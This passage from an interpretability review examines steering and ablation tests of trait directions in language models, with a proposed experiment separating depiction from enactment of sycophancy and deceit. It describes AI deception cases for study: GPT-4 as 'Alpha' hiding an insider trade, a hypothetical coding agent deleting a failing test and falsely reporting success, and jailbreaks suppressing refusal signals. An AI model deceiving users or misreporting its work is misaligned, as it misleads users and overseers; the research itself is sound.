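Successful steering also does not identify a unique direction. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) built vectors for five traits, including autonomy and deference. The largest cosine similarity between any two was 0.086 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular), yet the vectors moved behaviour along one shared axis. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a simple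 mathematical reason to expect some ambiguity. If later layers ignore a direction, adding it to any steering vector leaves the output unchanged. Their experiments are less persuasive, because they found that vectors pointing in quite different directions had similar effects, which would also happen if neither vector did much.

Keeping the edit to a natural size helps but isn't a complete safeguard. Makelov and colleagues describe how patching along one direction can activate a normally dormant pathway. Suppose an activation has two numbers, later layers use only the second, and the activation is (−1, 0) in the trait run and (1, 0) in the trait-free run. Copying the whole activation from one run to the other changes nothing downstream, because the second number is 0 in both. Patching only along the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The output can now change because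 the second number is 1, a value it had in neither run.

*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) revisits a real case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching along one direction cut a logit difference by 46.7%, but patching the entire activation containing that direction increased it by 8%. Ablation is vulnerable to the same problem. For example, removing the diagonal direction from (−1, 0) gives (−0.5, 0.5), which changes the second coordinate from 0 to 0.5. Replacing the whole activation is therefore a useful check on either test.

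### What "necessary" means in these experiments

Heimersheim and Nanda use the phrase "necessary to maintain", which is more careful than "necessary" alone. A removal test starts with a behaviour the model already shows and checks whether it continues. A direction is necessary in this sense if removing it reduces the behaviour. The result can depend on the model, the prompts, how the behaviour is measured, and where in the model the researcher removes the direction.

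The choice of model matters because the same extraction method can find a working direction in one model but not in another. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) tested eight models from two families and found, in only some of them, a direction that affected whether the model gave in to pushback.

Whether a direction controls a behavior can depend on the prompt, even within one model. Wang and colleagues controlled safety refusals with a single direction. It still worked when the prompt also told the model to refuse anything harmful, but not reliably when the prompt told the model to refuse everything.

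The result can also depend heavily on where researchers intervene. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* points out that removing the refusal direction at one token suppresses refusal only weakly, but removing it everywhere suppresses it strongly. A researcher who tried only the single-token removal might conclude that the model didn't need the direction.

A removal test needs some behaviour to remove. *The Pain Axis* (2026) used a direction to steer models into expressing distress, then ablated it on neutral prompts. The paper warns that finding no change there is weak evidence, because the models expressed no distress on those prompts to begin with. It adds that removing the direction would also produce no visible change if it affects behaviour through channels that the model already keeps out of its text.

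### Four combinations of results

Since steering and removal test different things, a direction can pass both, either or neither. Each outcome leaves more than one explanation open:

| Does adding the direction produce the behaviour? | Does removing it reduce the behaviour? | Possible explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The direction helps drive the behaviour on these prompts, or it represents something earlier that leads to the behaviour |
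| Yes | No | The model doesn't normally use the direction; or it does, but a second independent cause is enough; or the removal was too narrow |
| No | Yes | The direction is one of several causes that must act together; or it is a general precondition; or removing it damages the model |
| No | No | The direction only registers the subject; or the researcher chose the wrong layer, strength or direction |

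A general precondition is easy to mistake for a cause of the trait. Suppose a direction represents the fact that the user has stated an opinion. Removing it would end sycophantic agreement, because the assistant would no longer register an opinion to agree with. Adding it would not make the assistant sycophantic, because an assistant can register an opinion and then correct it. Measuring other behaviours during the removal can expose a precondition. If the assistant also stops correcting users who are wrong, the direction is needed for responding to opinions in general.

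When a behaviour needs several parts to act together, removing one can stop the behaviour, but adding that one alone doesn't produce it. A later part that has already combined the parts' outputs can pass both tests. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron (a single unit in the network) responds to the combination. Copying the head's output into a run on random words doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing, but copying the neuron's output does.

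If a direction fails both tests, it is more plausible that it only represents the subject, provided the tests could have detected an effect. One way to check this is to run the same procedure on a direction already known to matter in that model. Running it on a random direction shows how much the behaviour changes under an edit unrelated to the trait.

### Clarifying questions in Llama

Jalal-Kamali ran both tests on one behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B, asking clarifying questions, and controlled for the most obvious errors. The model asked such a question on 42 of 100 requests, which included one to comfort a friend whose father had just died. The direction was the mean activation at the last token of the prompt for requests that drew a question, minus the mean for the others.

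An average over a small set of prompts also reflects incidental features of those prompts. If several of the requests that drew questions happened to concern office emails, part of the direction might represent office emails. This risk is considerable here because the residual stream has 8,192 dimensions, and some direction will separate almost any 50 examples by chance. Jalal-Kamali therefore computed the direction from half of the requests and tested it on the other half. For the ablation, he then swapped the halves so that every request was used once for testing. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, which is good evidence that they represent largely the same thing.

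In the steering test, the model asked questions on 0%, 4%, 16%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 86% of the test requests at strengths of −12, −6, −3, 0, 3, 6 and 12, respectively. The reported rise from 0% to 86% compares the two extremes. The part that bears on sufficiency is the rise from the unsteered rate of 40% to 86%, which came from adding the direction. The replies stayed fluent at both extremes, and at strength 12 the model asked for several clarifications at once.

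Ablating the trait direction at all 80 layers reduced the number of questions from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half, and from 23 to 5 out of 50 in the other. Removing a random direction left the counts almost unchanged, at 19 and 23, even though it altered the wording of 42 and 44 of the 50 replies.

To judge whether such a drop could be luck, Jalal-Kamali used McNemar's test, which suits experiments that run the same items under two conditions. The test counts only the requests whose label changed. If removal had no real effect, a change in either direction would be equally likely. In one half, the model stopped asking a question on 14 requests and started asking one on 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.4% of the time. In the other half, the model stopped asking a question on all 18 requests whose label changed, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000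 trials.

The judges' labels give some further evidence that ablation did not reduce the model to nonsense. Their category for clarifying questions also included off-task replies, so nonsense should have raised the count. The panel included Llama itself, but excluding its judgments changed no steering rate by more than two percentage points.

The model asked 44 questions before ablation and 14 after it, so Jalal-Kamali concludes that the direction carries most of the behaviour but not all of it. On those 14 requests, the model's activations had no component along the direction at any layer, so something else was enough to prompt a question. This could be a separate cause, or it could reflect an error in estimating the direction. If the two halves' directions differ from one true direction only by independent noise, each has a cosine similarity of about 0.91 with it (the square root of 0.82).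 Removing the estimated direction would then leave about 18% of whatever lay along the true one. That might be enough to prompt a question on requests where the model had a strong tendency to ask one.

It is less clear what the direction represents. Jalal-Kamali trained a probe to predict from the 70-billion-parameter model's activations whether it would ask a question, and the probe was 87% accurate. A similar probe on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, which had written none of the replies, was 72% accurate. Some requests were more ambiguous than others, and the small model's activations could reflect that too. The direction may therefore partly represent how ambiguous a request is, which then leads the larger model to ask about it. If so, both tests would give the same results. For these requests, this model and this panel of judges, the experiment still shows that most of the clarifying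 questions depended on the direction.

### When a behaviour has more than one cause

A removal test applies an old philosophical idea about causes. In the version David Lewis formalised in 1973, one event depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers have adopted this idea along with its best-known difficulty. If Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it, then the breakage depends on neither rock individually. Yet it would be odd to conclude that neither rock broke the bottle. Philosophers call such an effect *overdetermined*.

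The same thing can happen with trait directions. Suppose an assistant agrees with the user when the sum of its activation's components along two directions exceeds 3, and each component is 4 on a typical sycophantic reply. Removing either one leaves 4, so the assistant still agrees and each direction looks unnecessary. Removing both leaves 0, so the assistant stops agreeing.

Steering has an effect and removal does not for each of these directions, as with the idle subject marker at the start of this section. Two further experiments can distinguish these directions from the idle one. The first is to steer by an amount that the model reaches on its own. Here a push of 4 is enough to produce agreement, whereas the idle direction needed a push far outside its normal range. The second is to remove several candidate directions together. *The Pain Axis* used a similar design, removing two target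 directions separately, together, and in combination with directions for fear and negative emotion.

Mueller recommends both adding a component where it is inactive and removing it where it is active, as well as testing sets of components. But twenty candidate directions already have more than a million possible combinations, so researchers have to search selectively, for instance by removing the most effective direction first and then looking for the next.

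That kind of search works well for a related case, which philosophers call *preemption*. Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she had missed. Similarly, some attention heads take over a task only when another head fails. Removing the main head reveals the backup, and removing both can then show how much the model relied on the pair. When two causes act at the same time, however, removing one does not show where to look for the other.

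It is unclear how often redundancy makes a removal test miss a real cause. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination, in which several active causes are each enough to produce the effect, in a large language model. He also noted that several causes of one effect usually add up. Removing one then still weakens the behaviour, and a sensitive measure will detect the change. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, have since found redundant connections in GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model works out which of two people receives a drink. Removing one connection from a redundant group barely changed the output.

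They found these groups by patching in both directions and picking out the connections that could restore the behaviour but weren't needed to maintain it, which avoided having to try every combination. The redundant connections nearly always came from parts of the model that did the same job. So if a sycophancy direction passes the steering test at a natural strength but fails the removal test, it makes sense to look for the missing cause among other directions that respond to the same feature of the conversation.

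## What result would separate the behaviour from talk about it?

Suppose an assistant agrees with fewer of its users' mistakes after researchers remove a sycophancy direction. The direction affected the behaviour, but removing it might also have left the model unable to write dialogue for a flatterer or to recognise flattery in someone else's conversation. To separate the behaviour from talk about it, researchers have to measure all three in the same model under the same removal, once for a direction taken from stories and once for a direction taken from the assistant's own conduct.

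### The crossed experiment

The experimenter first computes two directions, each a difference between mean activations. The depiction direction is the mean on scenes with a flatterer minus the mean on scenes in which a frank character meets the same situation. The enactment direction is computed from the assistant's replies to users who state something false. It is the mean on replies that agree with the false statement minus the mean on replies that correct it. The prompts for these replies should not mention flattery or ask for it, because that would reintroduce flattery as a topic.

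The experimenter then removes each direction separately, removes a random direction for comparison, and each time scores the model on:

- its own behaviour, such as how often it agrees with a claim it knows to be false;
- portrayal, or how well it writes or describes a character who flatters;
- recognition, or how often it can tell which of two transcripts contains flattery;
- unrelated competence, such as arithmetic, coding and general knowledge.

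Portrayal needs its own score because it doesn't always follow from general ability. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) tests how well models play villains and deducts points for lapses of character, such as a manipulator who gives away the location of a key too easily. Models with high general proficiency did not always play villains faithfully. It would also make sense to have the model write a miser. If the miser gets worse along with the flatterer, removing the direction has probably damaged the model's ability to write fiction in general.

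The two directions will usually overlap, which complicates the comparison. Call the depiction direction $d$ and the enactment direction $e$, both of length one. If an activation lies wholly along $e$, removing $d$ reduces its component along $e$ by a fraction $(d \cdot e)^2$. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.52 between directions for instructed and uninstructed fabrication in Llama-3.1-70B, where chance would give about 0.01. With that much overlap between $d$ and $e$, removing $d$ would reduce the component along $e$ by about 27%, so a modest fall in the "wrong" score could come from geometry alone. One remedy is to remove only the part of $d$ that is perpendicular to $e$, $d - (d \cdot e)\,e$, rescaled to length one, which leaves every activation's component along $e$ unchanged.

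### What each hypothesis predicts

The four hypotheses differ in which scores should fall when researchers remove a direction that is active in both settings. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| What the removed direction does | Agrees with claims it knows are false | Writes a convincing flatterer | Picks out the flattering transcript | Answers unrelated questions correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
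| (Nothing removed) | 60% | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| (Random direction removed) | 59% | 94% | 90% | 79% |
| Registers only the subject | 59% | 40% | 62% | 79% |
| Drives depiction and enactment | 15% | 40% | 88% | 79% |
| Drives only enactment | 15% | 94% | 89% | 79% |
| Represents an earlier judgement | 70% | 91% | 65% | 79% |
| (Removal damages the model) | 20% | 35% | 55% | 41% |

If the direction represents only the subject of flattery, removing it leaves sycophantic agreement near 60% but lowers the model's ability to write a flatterer from 95% to 40%. Recognition of flattery also falls, towards the 50% expected from guessing, because the model has lost information about what flattery is or where it occurs. If recognition stayed at 90% instead, the direction would look less like a subject label and more like something that shapes how fictional characters behave. Later parts of the model may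 not use the label at all, in which case no score falls. A failed removal would give the same result, so the two can be distinguished only if the same procedure has an effect on a direction already known to matter.

If a direction drives both the model's own agreement and its portrayal of a flattering courtier, ablating it reduces both. The model may still recognise flattery, since judging a transcript doesn't require producing any. If the direction drives only the model's own behaviour, ablating it reduces agreement but leaves the portrayal unchanged.

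If the direction carries an earlier judgement, such as "this claim is false", removing it should not make the assistant more honest. Agreement might even rise, because the assistant used that judgement to correct the user in 40% of cases. Recognition of flattery should fall where it depends on detecting the falsehood. To distinguish such a judgement from a subject label, the experimenter can ask the model to mark plain statements, with no flattery, as true or false. Removing the direction should lower that score if it carries a judgement about falsehood, but not if it only labels flattery.

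Testing two directions helps rule out a difference in difficulty between the tasks. Suppose removing the depiction direction ruins portrayal but leaves agreement intact. Writing a good scene may be harder than agreeing with someone, so any disturbance would hurt it more. But if removing the enactment direction then lowers agreement to 15% and leaves portrayal at 94%, difficulty can't explain both results. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a *double dissociation*. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found one between producing harmful answers and refusing to give them, since impairing either left the other intact.

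If removing either direction lowers both scores, and overlap between the directions doesn't explain the result, a shared cause becomes much more plausible. A one-way result is harder to interpret. If removing the depiction direction lowers agreement but removing the enactment direction doesn't affect portrayal, the assistant's conduct may depend on a general representation of flattery, and the enactment direction may capture a later step that portraying a flatterer doesn't require.

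### When both scores fall

The first two score columns are similar for a damaged model and a model that has lost a shared driver. Agreement falls by 40 points in one and 45 in the other, and portrayal by 60 and 55. Recognition differs more in this example, at 55% in the damaged model and 88% in the other, but it might not if the model also used the shared driver to recognise flattery. Unrelated competence is a safer way to tell them apart, at 41% in the damaged model and 79% in the other.

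A damaged model agrees less often because it produces nonsense instead, so it helps to record what replaces the agreement. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, classify each answer by whether it matches the user's claim and whether it is correct. When the user is wrong, the model can agree with the error, give the right answer, or give some other wrong answer. Suppose that before a direction is removed, the model agrees 60% of the time and gives the right answer 40% of the time. If the direction drives sycophancy, removing it might result in 15% agreement, 84% right answers and 1% other wrong answers. If removing it damages the model instead, the split might be 20%, 30% and 50%. Sycophancy falls in both cases, but the model becomes more honest only in the first, where it corrects the user more often.

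The same classification also applies to replies to users who are right. If agreement with true claims drops from 96% to 50% along with agreement with false ones, the removed direction represented agreement in general, and removing it has made the assistant contrary. A trivia test would miss this, so the competence measure should include behaviours closely related to the trait as well as unrelated tasks. Orgad and colleagues found this kind of side effect when they removed weights that support harmful answers. Scores on general benchmarks fell little, but the models became more likely to refuse innocent requests for financial advice.

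*Cyclic Ablation* (2025) ranked sparse autoencoder features by how strongly they responded to deceptive examples relative to truthful ones. Over ten cycles, it ablated the deceptive features, then fine-tuned the model only on deceptive examples to see whether deception returned. The deception score kept recovering, but perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, kept rising. The ablation, the repeated training on deceptive text, or both could have caused that rise. Because the model's general language ability was declining, a drop in deception in the later cycles is poor evidence that the ablated features drove the deception.

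### Scoring what the assistant does

The behaviour score is only as reliable as the method that produces it, and the most convenient method is to have another language model read and rate the replies. For example, a coding agent might delete a failing test, tell the user that all the tests pass, and write in its working notes that it will hide the deletion. After researchers remove a direction, the agent might still delete the test and report success, but no longer mention hiding anything in its notes. A judge that looks for words like "hide" and "mislead" would record a fall in deceit, even though the user is as misled as before.

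This mistake is especially serious here. If a direction only represents the topic of deceit, removing it would stop the model from using words about deceit, but the model would still deceive. A judge that relies on those words would then make it look as if the model needs the direction to deceive.

Judges can also make the opposite mistake and count describing a trait as acting it out. Moskvoretskii and colleagues print a steered output in which the model continues a sentence about Alex by describing him as a psychopath without a conscience. The judge gave it 94.8 out of 100 for evil. That score is fair as a measure of how evil the character is, but the model hasn't treated anyone in the conversation badly.

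The safest scores are therefore based on the model's answers and actions. Vennemeyer and colleagues count a reply as sycophantic agreement when it repeats the user's false claim, and they use only questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt. Tone doesn't affect the score, so "I think 18 − 12 = 5" counts with or without a compliment. They score praise separately because an assistant can flatter a user who is right.

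For agents, the equivalent is the record of what they did. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools under pressure, compares what an agent tells the user with its execution record. A run counts as deceptive if the agent materially misleads the user about the task, its actions or their outcome and doesn't later correct it. An omission counts only if the agent knew the missing fact, the fact matters, and leaving it out gives the user a false picture. Honest uncertainty, open refusal and trust in a faulty tool that the agent had no reason to suspect don't count as deceptive. These rules would catch the deleted test regardless of what was in the notes.

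Random sampling introduces a further error, because a model usually picks each token by a weighted lottery. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gave models an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about it. In those cases where the sampling rule left the false answer possible, about one sampled reply in five was false, even though the model could prefer the true one. Shkolnikov instead measures the preference before anything is sampled:

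$$q_D = \frac{P(D)}{P(D) + P(T)}$$

Here $P(D)$ is the probability of the deceptive answer and $P(T)$ is the probability of the truthful one. Because some questions are worded in reverse, the deceptive answer is "Yes" in some and "No" in others, and Shkolnikov analyses the two sets separately. Otherwise, if removing the direction only made the model say "Yes" more often, that could look like a change in honesty.

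Open-ended replies will still need a judge, and someone has to check the judge's ratings. Luikham labelled 120 replies by hand and found that the judge agreed on 85% of the ratings for fabrication and 82% of those for omission. Some disagreements arose because the judge counted a reply as an omission when it left out details the user hadn't needed. Random controls also matter, because random directions can change the behaviour too. Steering against a fabrication direction made 86% to 97% of fabricated replies honest, depending on where the direction came from, but random directions of the same size did so for 35%.

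A judge's score also needs to be read alongside a coherence score. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B towards sycophancy on arithmetic questions. The judge's sycophancy rating rose from about 1 to 9.4 out of 10, but coherence was only 4.2 at that steering strength, compared with over 9 at half the strength. An incoherent model that echoes its prompt can easily appear to adopt the user's belief. In a removal test, the same incoherence could hide a real fall in sycophancy.

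### Identical replies in different contexts

Careful scoring doesn't help if the examples used to find the directions differ in more than the trait. If honest and deceptive replies use different words, the enactment direction may partly represent the wording. One solution is to keep the reply the same and change only the facts that determine whether it is a lie.

Bajwa and Poesio use pairs of this kind from an existing dataset. An AI salesperson assures a customer with a cotton allergy that a T-shirt is polyester. In one version the system prompt establishes that the shirt contains no cotton, and in the other that it is cotton. The reply is identical in both, so a direction that separates the two versions, measured only on the reply, can't depend on the reply's wording.

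The probe could still be relying on the context. The deceptive salesperson also has a reward for making the sale, and the model can carry any such difference forward into its activations on the reply. Some probes were trained on pairs that differed only in whether the system prompt described the assistant as honest or deceptive. On the T-shirt set, the best of these gave the deceptive version the higher score 99% of the time. On role-playing scenarios where the replies themselves differed, the best reached only 71%, where guessing would give 50%. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) isolates the effect of context by inserting replies that state nothing and so contain no lie. Probes could still distinguish honest from deceptive instructions.

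The ambiguity goes away if both the facts and the reply vary. Suppose the activation contains a contribution $a$ when the shirt is cotton, $b$ when the reply is "polyester", and $m$ when the reply contradicts the facts:

| | Reply: "cotton" | Reply: "polyester" |
|---|---|---|
| Shirt is cotton | $a$ (true) | $a + b + m$ (false) |
| Shirt is polyester | $m$ (false) | $b$ (true) |

The false cells average $(a+b)/2 + m$ and the true cells average $(a+b)/2$, so the difference of means is $m$. Using only the "polyester" column, which is the matched pair, would give a difference of $a + m$, and the direction would partly represent cotton.

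Only a mismatch between reply and facts remains in $m$, and this could be a judgement that the reply is false rather than a tendency to deceive. Adding cases where the customer already knows what the shirt is made of would help separate the two, because the reply would be just as false but couldn't mislead the customer.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found another contaminant, obedience. They asked for sums such as 7 + 6 with the answer in square brackets, and compared "(13)", which is correct but breaks the instruction, with "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. Many published lie-detection probes turned out to follow compliance, or how probable the text was, rather than truth. If an enactment direction represents compliance, removing it might well stop a model from lying on instruction, because the model would have stopped following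 instructions. The competence measure therefore ought to include instruction-following.

These pairs are useful for extracting a direction. In the removal test, the model has to write its own reply, and the test measures whether it now tells the customer that the shirt is cotton.

### When the scenario is itself a role-play

The salesperson is also a role assigned by the prompt, which raises doubts about whether the model is enacting deceit at all. The same doubts apply to some of the best-known evidence of deception in language models. In a 2023 experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, GPT-4 played an AI investment manager called Alpha at a fictional firm. It received an insider tip, traded on it and hid the source of the trade from its manager.

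Shkolnikov argues that such experiments show less than they seem to. If we give someone a misleading script to read aloud, listeners may be deceived, but the plan to deceive came from the script. Similarly, the researchers supplied Alpha's job, its pressures and a situation in which a dishonest trader would lie. On his view, the model may have predicted what such a trader would do without having any aim of its own to deceive, so the concealment could be depiction, like the courtier's compliments to the king.

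Shkolnikov tested the point on rebuilt versions of the trading scenario, with Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Some prompts gave a goal and a motive for concealment, while others also described the tactic of passing the trade off as based on public analysis. Describing the tactic raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 percentage points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Telling Alpha to maximise returns also made concealment more likely, even when concealment would have lost the money. That comparison was exploratory, but it suggests that the model was responding to the kind of character it had been given more than pursuing the character's stated goal.

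Researchers who treat these scenarios as evidence can reasonably reply that deceptive behaviour can do harm whoever supplied the objective, and Shkolnikov grants part of this reply. They can also use a removal test to study what the behaviour depends on inside the model, even if the prompt supplied every motive.

Von Klinski and colleagues make a similar choice on safety grounds. They had three models answer factual questions in 15 roles, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the default assistant consistently says when it has no reason to lie. The flat-earther's sincere claim that the Earth is flat is a lie by this definition. They concede that such answers are not clear cases of deception, but argue that the user receives the same false information either way.

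The scenarios also produce behaviour that a fixed script would not. Shkolnikov varied whether Alpha's manager, Amy, already knew about the tip. With no money at stake, concealment was 33 points more likely in Gemma and 13 in Qwen when she didn't know. The effect varied widely with the wording of the question, from 8 to 59 points in Gemma and from 1 to 25 in Qwen, but the models' answers still depended on whether they could mislead her. Skilled character writing could also explain this, since a competent novelist has a liar lie mainly to people who don't yet know the truth.

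It seems best to decide whether role-play is depiction or enactment by whether the assistant would mislead the person it is actually answering, rather than by definition. A user who asks for a scene with a crooked trader isn't misled by the trader's lies, but a customer who asks about a cotton allergy is misled if the sales assistant lies, even though a system prompt assigned the sales role. Many test scenarios fall between these cases because they deceive no real person, but the model may have no way to detect this.

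The crossed experiment can treat role-play as a separate setting, alongside plain conversation and stories. If removing a direction changes role-played deceit and stories but not plain conversation, then role-play belongs with depiction for that direction. If it changes both role-play and plain conversation, the trading scenario is better evidence about the assistant than the objection allows. The experimenter can keep the role itself from determining the result by putting true and false replies under the same role prompt, as von Klinski and colleagues did. Many probes that had looked successful failed once the prompt no longer distinguished true replies from false ones.

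### Harmful requests and refusals

Researchers have separated the subject of a request from the model's response to it in the related case of refusal. When a model refuses to explain how to make a bomb, the request is harmful and the reply is a refusal, so the difference in mean activations between refused harmful requests and accepted harmless ones could represent either harmfulness or refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent the two along distinct directions.

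*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes harmfulness from refusal by examining harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. Their activations resembled those of different requests at different tokens. At the last token of the user's instruction, accepted harmful requests had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that closes the user's turn, their activations were close to those of other accepted requests. The earlier position seems to encode mostly what the request is, and the later one what the model is about to do. Directions taken from the two positions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 in Llama 2.

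Steering with either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusal alone could not show that the directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which the usual response and the correct judgement called for opposite words. They told the model what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and had it answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. A word of acceptance now meant that the request was harmful, and a word of refusal meant that it was safe:

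| Request | Unsteered answer | Change along harmfulness direction | Change along refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | Added: "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | Added: "No" |

The bomb is the more informative case for the refusal direction, because the answer for the cake was already "No" and an unchanged answer shows little. With the bomb, adding the refusal direction produced "No", which in this task means that making a bomb is harmless. A direction that makes requests seem more dangerous would be unlikely to have that effect. The result suggests that the direction partly promotes words common in refusals, since answering "No" to a question isn't refusing anything.

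The same design would work for sycophancy. The behaviour and talk about it occur separately when the assistant discusses flattery frankly, and when it gives in to the user without mentioning flattery. For the recognition test, the user could insist that a flattering transcript contains no flattery. The assistant would then have to disagree to answer correctly, so the experimenter could tell a model that can no longer recognise flattery from one that simply agrees with whoever is asking.

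Zhao and colleagues also found that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. *HARC* (2026) has since used this finding to build a defence, training models to couple the harmfulness and refusal directions. But the causal evidence in the original experiment comes from steering, so it doesn't establish that models need either direction for their ordinary judgements or refusals.

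Orgad and colleagues come closer to the crossed experiment because they used removal. They estimated which of a model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) contributed most to harmful answers, excluded those important for ordinary tasks, and set the remaining ones to zero. Removing at most about one weight in 100,000 sharply reduced harmful answers, even after attacks that prevented refusal. The models could still largely refuse harmful requests, explain why they were dangerous and tell them from harmless ones. This result is close to the enactment-only row of the invented table. The method was designed to protect general abilities, but the ordinary tasks included no safety-related prompts, so it did not guarantee that the models would still understand harm.

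After the removal, the models often refused even to explain or identify harm, which looked at first like a loss of understanding. Orgad and colleagues had to start the models' answers for them to show that they could still do both. The same problem would probably recur with deceit, so if a model declines to write a con artist after a removal, that should not count as a failure to portray one.

### How close studies of deceit and sycophancy have come

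As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run the full crossed experiment on deceit or sycophancy. The studies of these traits each lack at least one essential part of it. Orgad and colleagues studied harmful answers, but they removed weights rather than directions and did not measure how well the model could write a harmful character.

Several experiments have taken a direction from human characters and applied it to the assistant. *Story Imprinting* lists examples besides the sycophancy features already described, including emotion vectors from stories that shift the assistant's preferences and vectors from teacher–student dialogues that give it a particular teacher's style. These experiments link the depiction of a trait to the assistant's own behaviour, but they use steering rather than ablation or patching.

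Luikham studied deceit in Llama-3.1-70B with two kinds of prompt, one that told the model to deceive and one that only gave it a reason to. Adding the direction from instructed deceit to the uninstructed prompts raised the average fabrication score from 6 to 85 out of 100, and subtracting it lowered the omission score from 50 to 17. But both settings test whether the model acts out deceit, and Luikham neither ablated a direction nor measured whether the model could still write about liars.

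Bajwa and Poesio measured recognition and behaviour separately. On the role-playing scenarios, steering towards deception moved the model's judgement of whether an honest transcript was deceptive by up to 35% of the normal gap between honest and deceptive transcripts, but it moved the judge's rating of the model's own replies by at most 1.3 points on a ten-point scale. This is consistent with a direction that mostly represents the topic of deception. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the replies already averaged 6.7 before steering, which left limited room for a rise, and nobody had checked the judge's ratings against human ones.

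In their work on sycophancy, Vennemeyer and colleagues projected out the directions for sycophantic agreement. They could then no longer detect that behaviour along its own direction, but could still detect genuine agreement and praise in later layers. Steering also still worked on one behaviour after they removed the directions for the other two. They didn't test whether the model stops agreeing with errors once its direction for sycophantic agreement is removed. Their main dataset could not have shown this, because the unsteered model almost never gave in to the user. A better starting point would be their harder set of questions on common misconceptions, which they used only for steering. On those questions, the model went along with the user's misinformation in 49.8% of its replies.

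## What can make a removal test mislead?

A removal test gives a false negative when the behaviour continues even though the model had been using the direction, and a false positive when the behaviour stops even though the model had not been using it. False negatives arise when the model compensates for the loss, when the researcher removes only part of the signal, or when the direction mostly represents something else.

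### Self-repair

Language models often compensate for a missing part while they run. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) noticed this in *The Hydra Effect* when two measures of a layer's importance disagreed. They tested a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played. The first measure was a layer's *direct effect*, the amount its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. The second was how far that logit fell when they replaced the layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Removing a layer should also disrupt every later layer that relies on it, so they expected the logit to fall by at least the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, it fell by less.

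To find out why, they recorded the direct effect of every later layer before and after the ablation. When they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer than it does in the intact model. Late MLP layers (which process each token position separately) often push the top answer's logit down, and they pushed it down less once the attention layer promoting that answer was gone.

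Suppose a layer adds 5 to the logit of "Sydney", so removing it should lower the logit by 5. If a later attention layer then adds 2 more than usual and a late MLP layer subtracts 1.5 less than usual, the logit falls by only 1.5. The later layers have made up 70% of the loss, about what McGrath and colleagues found at the middle layers, where compensation was strongest. Anyone who saw only the final drop would think the layer mattered less than a third as much as it does.

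McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers and did not establish whether models also compensate for the loss of a single feature. If models do, ablating a trait direction at every layer stops later layers from restoring that direction, but those layers can still produce the same behaviour by writing along a different one.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured self-repair after removing single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the correct next token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the remaining 0.3 as self-repair. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some self-repair, but it was very noisy. For some heads, the direct effect on a given token was almost no guide to the effect of removal there, and on some tokens the model overcompensated, so the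 correct token's logit rose. An average over many prompts can therefore hide a group of prompts on which the removal had its full effect.

Part of the repair is a side effect of arithmetic. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's length, a step known as layer normalisation. Removing something usually shortens the stream. The divisor then falls to a smaller number $S'$, and everything that is left counts for more:

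$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

The same thing happens with a direction. Taking a component of 2 out of an activation of length 10 leaves a length of $\sqrt{96}$, or about 9.8, so $S/S'$ is about 1.02. If the logit was 15 and the component had contributed 0.5 of it, the change is $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so rescaling has hidden more than half of the effect. Comparing two answers mostly avoids this problem, because multiplying a logit difference of 2 by 1.02 adds only 0.04. Rushing and Nanda estimate the contribution of rescaling at around 30% of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers, but they treat this as a rough indication. They suggest holding $S$ at its original value during the ablation.

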